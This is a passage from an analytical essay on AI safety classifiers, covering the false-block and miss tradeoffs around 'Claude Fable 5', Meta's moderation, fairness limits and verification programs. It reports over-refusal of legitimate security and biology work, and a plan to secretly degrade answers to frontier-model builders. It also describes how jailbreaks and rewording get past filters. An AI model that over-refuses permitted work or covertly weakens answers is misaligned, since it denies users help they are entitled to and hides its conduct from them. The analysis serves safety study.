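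The gain in robustness is less certain than the table makes it look. Attackers found 13 serious breaches of the oldest system in 695,000 attempts and one breach of the newest in 198,000. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four breaches. If breaches occur independently, that rate would still produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

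The refusal rates include harmful requests that the filters correctly blocked, so they are an upper limit on wrongful blocks. The rates are low partly because these filters cover a short list of weapons subjects, which few people ask about.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic gave up those low rates with Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. It said at launch that it could no longer be sure that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough. Fable 5's classifiers therefore covered a broad range of offensive computer work and most of biology and chemistry, and sent whatever they flagged to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted organizations got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

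Anthropic says it also deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on "requests that we know are likely benign" as a safety margin, and that this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a security professional's job but would also help a criminal. Fable 5 is meant to block both groups. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of these as a precaution. Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass, although some are still blocked because they fall inside the safety margin.

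A small example shows how the margin is supposed to work. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and the harmful ones begin at 70. If the filter acts at 70, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 15 lets through harmful requests that would normally score between 70 and 85. If the filter acts at 50, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would normally score between 50 and 65. The attacker has beaten the filter and gained almost nothing. With a threshold *θ* and harmful requests starting at *h*, a jailbreak that lowers scores by *j* releases something harmful only if

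j > h − θ

The cost is that the filter also stops everyone else's harmless requests between 50 and 70, every day, whether or not anybody is attacking.

This reasoning assumes that scores rise with harm and that a typical jailbreak lowers them only a little. Karne's experiments with indirect wording give reason to doubt both assumptions. If an attacker can reword a request for a working exploit so that it passes the filter, the safeguard has failed outside the margin. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks of Fable 5 to release a specific harmful behavior, though it thinks most will be minor.

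Tests before the launch suggest that the filters as a whole were strong. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and got no help with any of the requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic published all of these results itself. The results also don't show how much the margin contributed, because measuring that would require attacking Fable 5 with a narrower margin.

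### Almost all of biology

In biology, Anthropic went beyond a safety margin and intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The main reason was that a weapons program could describe its work in terms similar to legitimate medical research. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and work on live vaccines involves growing the pathogen they protect against.

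The other reason was time. A filter that only has to recognize biology is much easier to build than one that can tell vaccine research from weapons research. Anthropic estimated that waiting for the better filter would delay the release by weeks or months, so it gave everyone else the model in June and made biologists wait.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the two models, gives some reason to treat a miss in biology as severe. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Six pairs are very few, and the task was beneficial. Still, if a model can replace scarce expertise, a miss could add a lot to what an attacker could do alone. Anthropic concluded that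 the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

According to Anthropic, the filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The average can be this low even if the filters interrupt nearly every session on one subject. For example, if 3 sessions in 100 are about biology and the filters interrupt all of them and no others, the average is only 3 percent.

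Outside testers found roughly that pattern. The averages were moderate, and the figures for single subjects were extreme.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the results. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its set of ten general tests. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused ones and 56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

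A small unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 in virology. It blocked about half of the college chemistry and medicine questions and none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. With so few questions, the gap between 15 and 11 could be chance. Even so, the filter seems to have blocked questions mainly by subject rather than by how close they came to anything harmful.

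The safeguards also made the model harder for outsiders to evaluate. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to study attacks and wrongful blocks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to test the model because Anthropic would have stored its private questions.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

When users asked for help building frontier language models, Fable 5 was meant to keep answering, but less effectively and without the users noticing. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original system card, which listed rewriting the prompt and steering the model's internal states among the possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer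 than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Researchers objected immediately, and Anthropic apologized on June 11, two days after the launch. It began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 and notifying the user, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters as quite sensitive and frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden safeguards as the damaging part of the launch.

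Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduced, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and have very few false positives. This makes some sense, because an attacker who doesn't know a filter has acted won't look for a way around it.

But hiding the blocks also hides the mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that an open refusal soon reveals them. A researcher who gets a subtly worse answer doesn't know to complain and may build on it, which can do more harm than a refusal. People outside the company also couldn't easily have checked the 0.03 percent figure.

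### A breach in the margin

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

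Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This evidence suggests that the breach occurred where Anthropic had planned for breaches to occur, in routine defensive work that the filter blocked only as a precaution.

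This comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show that the same technique wouldn't have found harder ones. Finding a flaw is also easier for someone who knows where to look, and Anthropic doesn't say how much guidance the other models received. Anthropic reports that government researchers who later tested the safeguards, both before and after the fix, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

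Anthropic still trained a new classifier to close the gap, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. Poireault (2026) also reported that figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The figure doesn't cover the variations an adaptive attacker would try. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

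The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a number. If the company was right about the severity, this was an odd choice, because the cost rule would favor tolerating misses that give attackers nothing new over blocking more programmers. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which may answer them unless its own safeguards stop them. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws.

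The miss was expensive because the government's response kept the model off the market for nearly three weeks. A company that plans for harmless breaches therefore has to convince others that they are harmless, preferably before one happens. Otherwise it will have to repair every breach of the margin as if it were a breach of the core, and each repair may block more harmless requests.

### Loosening the filters

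On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own testing. The team had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. People can now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remains off limits.

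An 85 percent cut could mean that the filter became more lenient and let more harmful requests through, or that it became better at telling harmful requests from honest ones. Anthropic describes some of both. It verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the update, so readers can see the benefit to honest users but can't tell whether the update weakened protection.

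The update suggests that several more weeks of work could have prevented most of the wrongful blocks in June. They resulted largely from the earlier release and had little to do with the theoretical limits on filters.

The fallback model for biology also changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help an attacker with biology as much as Fable 5 could. But if Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, a flagged attacker now gets more help than in June.

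Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's figures of 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure matches the one from August, so both probably describe the same improvement. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, but he would also see such a shift early.

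By September, Anthropic was charging for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This makes attackers pay for failed attempts, in line with Bier's analysis of attackers, but honest users also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake. Anthropic says it chose the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

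Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says the newest version still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, with separate access programs for professionals.

We don't know how much harm the wide filters have prevented. If nobody has used Fable 5 to develop a weapon, the filters' extra margin may have stopped people who tried, a narrower filter might have stopped them too, or nobody capable may have tried. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, but it isn't a fair comparison because Anthropic chooses who can use it.

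Anthropic could find out more by running a narrow classifier in shadow mode on Fable 5's traffic, much as Cunningham and colleagues did on Sonnet 4.5's. Experts could then examine a sample of the requests that only the wide filter blocked. If 1 in 10,000 of these were harmful, the margin would be worthwhile as long as a miss was more than 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful block. The sample would still leave out attackers whom the margin had deterred.

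### Meta accepts more minor violations

Meta's complaint about its filters was that they took down too many harmless posts. In January 2025, it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and high-severity violations. Meta would stop scanning for less severe violations and act on them only when a user reported them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its systems would also need "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing anything, and more removals would require several reviewers.

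The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could stop enforcement in 97 percent of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. That figure describes how much enforcement Meta might give up, not how much more harmful content people would see.

Meta answers the second question by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Meta said in an early statement, quoted by Social Media Today, that it had seen no meaningful effect on prevalence and measurably fewer enforcement mistakes. It then announced in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, while prevalence was largely unchanged "for most problem areas".

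Two kinds of content on Facebook were exceptions. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, an increase of roughly 30 to 50 percent, though still only about 9 views in 10,000. Meta attributed both rises mainly to a surge of violating posts in March and, for violent content, also to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

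A quarter later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said more directly that violent and graphic content had increased on Facebook "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". This is probably the best evidence in the case that Meta exchanged one error for the other, since a company has little reason to blame its own policy for a bad result. Meta also took additional measures to limit the increase, including better guidance for enforcement, so it had apparently accepted more of this error in January than it was willing to tolerate by summer.

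The halving of mistakes is harder to interpret. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, noted that Meta had not disclosed how it calculated the figure. SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, argues that mistakes fell because Meta reduced enforcement, since a company that removes fewer posts will also remove fewer by mistake.

Simple arithmetic supports SMEX's point. Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If it now removes a random 500 of these, it makes about 50 mistakes and leaves about 450 violating posts up. If it instead leaves up the 500 it was least sure about, it might make only 20 mistakes and leave 420 violating posts up. Mistakes fall by at least half in both cases, but only in the second has Meta chosen well which posts to leave up.

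Precision, the share of removals that are correct, would distinguish the two. It stays at 90 percent in the first case and rises to 96 percent in the second. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced global data on precision, which is an improvement, although precision doesn't count violating posts that stay up. According to the same report, Meta would publish twice a year instead of four times, starting in 2026, to match the schedule of European reporting requirements.

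Prevalence has its own weakness because it depends on what the rules forbid. Meta also loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. A post that the rules now allow no longer counts as a violation, so the prevalence of hate speech could fall even if people saw the same posts as before.

Relying on user reports may also lead companies to miss the more harmful posts, because people report the posts that bother them, and that is only loosely related to severity. Members of a private group who all enjoy a cruel post are unlikely to report it, however much it hurts the person it is about.

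Meta's published comparisons are between quarters, and the surge in March shows how much events can affect them. For a cleaner test, Meta could have kept the old threshold for a random half of posts, applied the new one to the rest, and had reviewers judge a sample from each half by the same rules. That would have measured both kinds of error, but it would not have measured the effect on users very well, since everyone would have seen posts from both halves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate noted that some of the January changes applied at first only in the United States. Those changes allow a rougher comparison with other countries, but the new hate speech rules took effect worldwide at once.

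## Who bears the wrongful blocks?

Anthropic and Meta mostly report their errors as averages, which don't show whether the wrongful blocks are spread across many people or fall on a few. For any group of users,

group's block rate = overall block rate × (group's share of the blocks) / (group's share of the requests)

Suppose an assistant gets 1 million harmless requests a week and wrongly blocks 500 of them, or 0.05 percent. The newest filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested had the same refusal rate. Suppose also that microbiologists send 800 of the requests and get 450 of the blocks. The assistant then blocks 56 percent of microbiologists' requests but only 0.005 percent of everyone else's. At that rate, someone outside the profession could send a request every day for 50 years and expect about one wrongful block.

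### Defenders and biologists

In computer security, defenders need the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but the three language models tested refused 12.2 percent. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malware and none of those about reading logs. The models themselves refused, without a separate filter, and the count includes vague answers. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

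Campbell and colleagues emphasize vocabulary, but defenders could not have avoided most refusals by choosing different words. The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others. These rates imply that only about 5 percent of all prompts contained such words, and that nearly nine in ten of the refused prompts did not.

Telling the models that they had permission didn't help the students either. The models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. After the researchers removed the claim from the refused prompts, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it on a second try.

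How often biologists are refused depends heavily on which model they use. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target. For example, one task asks for a protein that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across the models.

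Those rates combine benign, borderline and dual-use targets, so they aren't rates of wrongful blocks. But a third of the prompts were benign, so a model that refused 94.6 percent of all prompts must have refused more than 80 percent of the benign ones. Some refusals in the riskiest group may also have been wrongful, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment.

Stricter models weren't always better at telling risky prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the refusal rate for risky prompts minus the rate for benign ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so the change probably burdened honest researchers without any benefit.

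The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has more encouraging results. The AI model Beam responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of 144 harmless biology prompts, some of them about sensitive subjects. Twelve other models responded appropriately to between 97.7 and 100 percent. Beam also refused 64.6 percent of high-risk requests, a higher share than all but one of the other models. The harmless prompts may have been easier than Weidener and colleagues' design tasks, but the results show that a model can refuse many high-risk requests and still answer nearly all harmless requests, at least of some kinds.

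Refusals do more damage when a program uses a model for a series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a model wrongly refuses 5 percent of steps, independently of one another, a 20-step job has a 36 percent chance of finishing without a refusal. An unattended program may be unable to rephrase a refused request, as a person could.

Evidence that AI safety researchers are wrongly blocked is mostly anecdotal, like Resilient Cyber's account of a search for jailbreak research that triggered Fable 5's filter, but researchers have reason to expect such blocks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the filters block requests for the model to repeat its reasoning word for word, and don't pass them to a weaker model. This is meant to stop people from extracting the reasoning, but someone studying how the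 model reasons might make the same request. The filters also check files and search results that the model reads, so a researcher with a folder of jailbreak examples could trigger them with an innocent question.

### Dialects and languages

People can also face more wrongful blocks because of how they write. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets that people had labeled for offensiveness. One classifier flagged about 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. The bias came partly from the labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect. That same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found similar bias in all five Twitter datasets they examined.

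Newer filters have a related weakness in Southeast Asian languages. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models on prompts in English and seven of these languages, scoring each model out of 100 on how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. On general prompts, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese had the worst results. The score doesn't distinguish misses from wrongful blocks, so speakers of these languages may get more of either or both.

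The gap varies widely by model. Llama Guard 4 scored 92.6 in English and 84.6 in the other languages, while Google's Gemma 3, a general model with 27 billion parameters, scored 89.3 and 87.5. So developers can probably narrow the gap with better training. Cultural questions may be harder, because the annotators disagreed more about them. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others didn't.

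### Why both error rates can't be equal

Better training can't always give two groups the same error rates. The proof came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who didn't reoffend, the score had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and, separately, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both findings could be true, and that some disparity of this kind is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates.

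The same applies to filters. In a made-up example, 1,000 requests come from people asking about software security and 1,000 from people asking about health, and the security group includes more attackers.

| | Security | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 206 | 59 |
| Harmless requests | 794 | 941 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 200 | 50 |
| Miss rate | 2.9% | 15.3% |
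| Wrongful block rate | 25.2% | 5.3% |

This filter's verdicts are calibrated because, in both groups, a blocked request has a 50 percent chance of being harmful and a passed one has a 1 percent chance. Yet the filter is nearly five times as likely to block an honest person asking about security as an honest person asking about health.

Chouldechova's argument takes only a few steps. Let π be the share of a group's requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *q* the share of blocked requests that are harmful. Out of *N* requests, the filter blocks π(1 − *m*)*N* harmful ones. For each of these, it also blocks (1 − *q*)/*q* harmless ones. The group has (1 − π)*N* harmless requests in total, so

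wrongful block rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − q) / q × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same *q* and *m* but different values of π, their wrongful block rates must differ. The only exceptions are a filter that never blocks anything harmless and one that catches nothing harmful.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores. Let *x* be the average score of a group's harmless requests and *y* the average score of its harmful ones. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, they add up to the number of harmful requests, so

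(1 − π)x + πy = π

which rearranges to (1 − π)x = π(1 − y). Two groups with different values of π can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the filter is always right.

### Choosing whom to burden

The team could equalize the wrongful block rates in the table by letting through 158 of the 200 harmless security requests it now blocks. But it can't tell these from the harmful requests it blocks, so it would have to let through about 158 of those too, raising the miss rate for security to 80 percent. It could instead block many more health questions, until it turned away a quarter of the honest people in each group, but this wouldn't help anyone with a security question.

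A single cost-weighted threshold for both groups avoids these losses but leaves the burden unequal. It minimizes total cost if each kind of error costs the same in both groups. That assumption is doubtful when the same people are blocked repeatedly, because an assistant that wrongly refuses half of someone's requests is useless for work, whereas one lost answer a year is a nuisance. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging security requests partly by how much they help defenders and how often legitimate users make them. Under the cost rule, greater help to defenders raises the cost of a wrongful block, and more frequent legitimate use lowers the probability that the request is harmful.

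The difference in π may also be a labeling error. If annotators label harmless messages in one dialect as offensive, as in Sap and colleagues' data, speakers of that dialect will seem to send more harmful messages than they do. The filter can then look calibrated when measured against the same faulty labels. A team should have people who know the dialect check a sample of the labels before it accepts a higher rate of blocks as unavoidable.

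A more accurate filter would wrongly block far fewer requests from both groups, even when the difference is real. If 90 percent of blocked requests were harmful instead of 50 percent, the wrongful block rate would be at most 2.9 percent for security and 0.7 percent for health. The ratio would still be about four to one.

### Verified access

A company can also check who is asking. Suppose it offers verification to everyone whose security requests the filter blocked, and approves 80 percent of the honest people and 5 percent of the attackers. If each person sent one request, 160 honest people and 10 attackers regain access. Verification is worthwhile if a miss is less than 16 times as bad as a wrongful block.

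The 40 honest people without approval are now worse off in one respect, because the company has more reason to keep blocking them. Nothing about them has changed, but the filter's remaining blocks also include 190 harmful requests, so the chance that a blocked request is harmful has risen from 50 to 83 percent.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, Red Team Access covers authorized attacks to test a system, and Specialized Access covers testing critical systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in two days. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's blog post,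 describes being approved a few days after registering.

The higher tiers require much more. A small testing firm without an industry credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show recent work for a client. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access, and that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A competent defender could therefore be turned down because of where they work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Even approved users may face some wrongful blocks.

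OpenAI has a similar program. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes its three levels of access with an example. If someone asks for code that demonstrates a published software flaw, standard GPT-5.5 flags or declines the request, but the same model writes the code for a verified defender. If the defender then asks to run it against a live target, only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialized work, complies. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, individuals can verify their identity online, while businesses apply through an OpenAI representative.

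Both companies require strong account security, which makes sense because a stolen verified account would give an attacker the defender's access. Anthropic also requires data retention by default so it can monitor for misuse. Some honest people will find these conditions hard to accept. A researcher investigating government spyware, for example, may not want a company to hold a copy of their passport alongside a record of their questions.

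OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programs offer little to people without an institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organizations and limits use to "institutionally authorized" research. Applicants must also promise to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone misuses their access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but it is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. Anthropic's life sciences program is also for organizations.

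Access rules can reasonably be stricter for biology than for security, because a passport doesn't show whether someone has a proper laboratory or supervision, and failing to block a dangerous request could do far more harm. But the rule excludes independent biologists, however careful they are. Biologists at institutions may also have to wait. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development questions. Biologists and chemists on the plan had to use the weaker Opus models.

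Verification does not help people whom the filter wrongly blocks because of their dialect or language. They have no credential to show, and most have no special reason to seek one, so only a better filter would help them.

### After the block

With visible notices, people at least know that something has gone wrong. When a filter in Claude's own apps switches the conversation to a weaker model, a notice appears and a label shows which model answered. The user can edit the message and try again, or report a mistake. Anthropic uses these reports to improve its filters, but that helps later users more than the person who lost an answer. For example, a student defending a server during an attack needs help before the filter can be improved.

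People who use Claude through another company's product may not be told when a weaker model answers a blocked request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain how developers can have blocked requests retried on Opus 4.8. If the filter acts before a streamed answer begins, the weaker model's answer appears with no signal in the stream. The developer can find the switch in the usage record, but the user won't know about it unless the developer tells them.

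When OpenAI flags a security request, it suggests that the user rephrase the request if the flag seems wrong. This advice is as useful to an attacker as to an honest user.

The person whose request is blocked may also have to pay for it. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic didn't charge for input if a filter stopped a request before the model produced any output. Under its later rule for Opus 5 and 5.5, it charges for such requests if the filter covers biology, extracting the model's reasoning or developing frontier language models, but cybersecurity blocks are still free. If any filter interrupts an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and the output up to that point. An answer from the fallback model costs extra, at that model's rates.

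Anthropic charges for these blocks to disrupt attacks, but honest users may pay most of the charges even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 100 in 1 million requests are harmful. If a filter catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the rest, or about 500 harmless requests, honest users pay for about 85 percent of the blocked requests.

Anthropic could shift more of the cost to attackers by charging only after an account's first 20 blocked requests in a month. Someone who triggers the filter occasionally would pay nothing, while an attacker with 1,000 blocked requests in a month from one account would pay for 980. But attackers could avoid some charges by opening more accounts, and a microbiologist could easily use up the allowance in a week.

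## Is a failure placed on purpose morally worse than one nobody chose?

A microbiologist whose questions a filter keeps blocking may feel wronged as well as inconvenienced, because someone at the company decided that the filter should make mistakes in her field. Someone harmed because the filter missed a dangerous request could make the same complaint if the team had deliberately made the filter more lenient in that subject.

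The case for this complaint is that the designer knew errors would occur and chose who would be exposed to them, when she could have chosen others. Unlike a careless designer, she thought about these people and exposed them anyway, with plenty of time to decide. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) applies this reasoning to software that decides what a self-driving car hits when it can't avoid a crash. A driver who swerves in panic and kills someone is unlikely to be prosecuted for that alone, but a programmer who wrote the rule a year earlier can't use panic as an excuse. Lin warns that a death the programmer had planned for could look like "premeditated homicide".

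But Lin adds that it could be gross negligence if the programmer never realized her rule could kill. Refusing to think about where the errors will fall therefore doesn't excuse a designer. Some errors are unavoidable, and refusing to choose where they fall can leave people in much greater danger. The invented assistant's filters A and B miss the same number of harmful requests, but a team that refuses on principle to choose, and happens to end up with B, causes 4,995 more points of harm a week than it would with A.

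This reply justifies making a choice, but not every choice that lowers the total. A team might lower the total by exposing one small group to all the remaining errors, or by using some people as bait for attackers. Whether such a plan is acceptable depends on what it does to those people.

### Intended and foreseen harm

According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, causing harm as a means to a good end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Only the first pilot intends the deaths. The second still needs a good enough reason and must keep deaths as low as possible.

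A quick test is whether the plan would still succeed if nobody got hurt. The second pilot's plan would, and he would be glad to learn that the houses were empty. The first pilot's plan could also pass, even though it seems to depend on killing civilians. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the civilians only need to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they all survived in deep shelters without the enemy knowing, the plan would still work.

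Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine to address this objection. In what he calls direct agency, someone deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The first pilot needs civilians under his bombs, whether or not they die, while the second has no use for them. Quinn thought direct agency harder to justify because it treats the victims as available for someone else's purposes. So with a filter, it helps to ask whether the plan would work if nobody in the chosen region were hurt, and whether it would work if nobody were there at all.

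Suppose a team lets its defense miss more lock-picking requests so that it can concentrate on nerve gas. The plan would work just as well if no burglar ever used the answers, or if there were no homes to burgle, and the team would be glad if no one were robbed. The victims' losses are a side effect because the plan doesn't depend on them or their homes.

The answer changes if the team uses the weak subject as a decoy, as in Bier's model of attackers who choose among targets. Suppose a loose filter on one kind of fraud against small shops draws criminals away from attacks on hospitals. The plan would work even if every fraud failed, as long as criminals kept trying, but it needs the shops as targets. The shopkeepers are therefore part of the plan, much like the civilians under the first pilot's bombs, and on Quinn's view the team needs a stronger justification for exposing them. Protecting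 hospitals may well be strong enough. A decoy that hurts nobody, such as a rude poem, needs no justification.

Blocks inside a safety margin are harder to classify as intended losses or side effects. Anthropic's margin for Claude Fable 5 would have protected people equally well if no honest person had sent a request that fell inside it, which suggests that the lost answers were a side effect. But Anthropic intended to stop requests it knew were probably harmless, and the lost answers were a direct result.

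*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) gives an example that makes this uncertainty less important. Summoning someone for jury duty deliberately involves her in the court's plans and restricts her liberty, so it seems to be harmful direct agency, yet hardly anyone thinks it especially wrong. Quinn's answer was that his principle applies only to acts that would violate a right anyway. Most people have no right to an answer from a chatbot, so the principle wouldn't cover most blocks, although a hospital that had paid for answers about overdoses might have a legitimate complaint.

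Fable 5's secretly weakened answers to people building frontier language models come closer to intended harm, because the plan depended on those users getting worse help. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding them up, not to set them back, but a researcher who unknowingly builds on a bad answer may end up worse off than with no answer.

### Where the test falls short

Passing Quinn's test doesn't make a plan acceptable. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, imagine a bomb lying beside some valuable library books. In one version, we send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, we carry it across the library ourselves, set it down on the table where she is working, and run. We use Mary only in the first version, so on Quinn's account the second should be easier to justify. Fischer and colleagues find that implausible, and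 it is hard to disagree, since we could have warned her or put the bomb somewhere else.

A team that moves errors onto people who play no part in its plan may be in the same position as the person who carried the bomb. It still has to ask whether it could have warned those people or moved the errors where they would hurt fewer people.

Judging an act by its motive can also mislead. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a surgeon who refrains from killing a patient for his organs only because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague would disapprove. His reason is contemptible, but he is still right not to kill the patient. Similarly, a company might set a wide safety margin on its filter mainly to avoid bad headlines. That would count against the company's character, but the filter would have the same effect on the people it protects or blocks as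 if the company's motives had been pure.

### Moving a threat onto someone else

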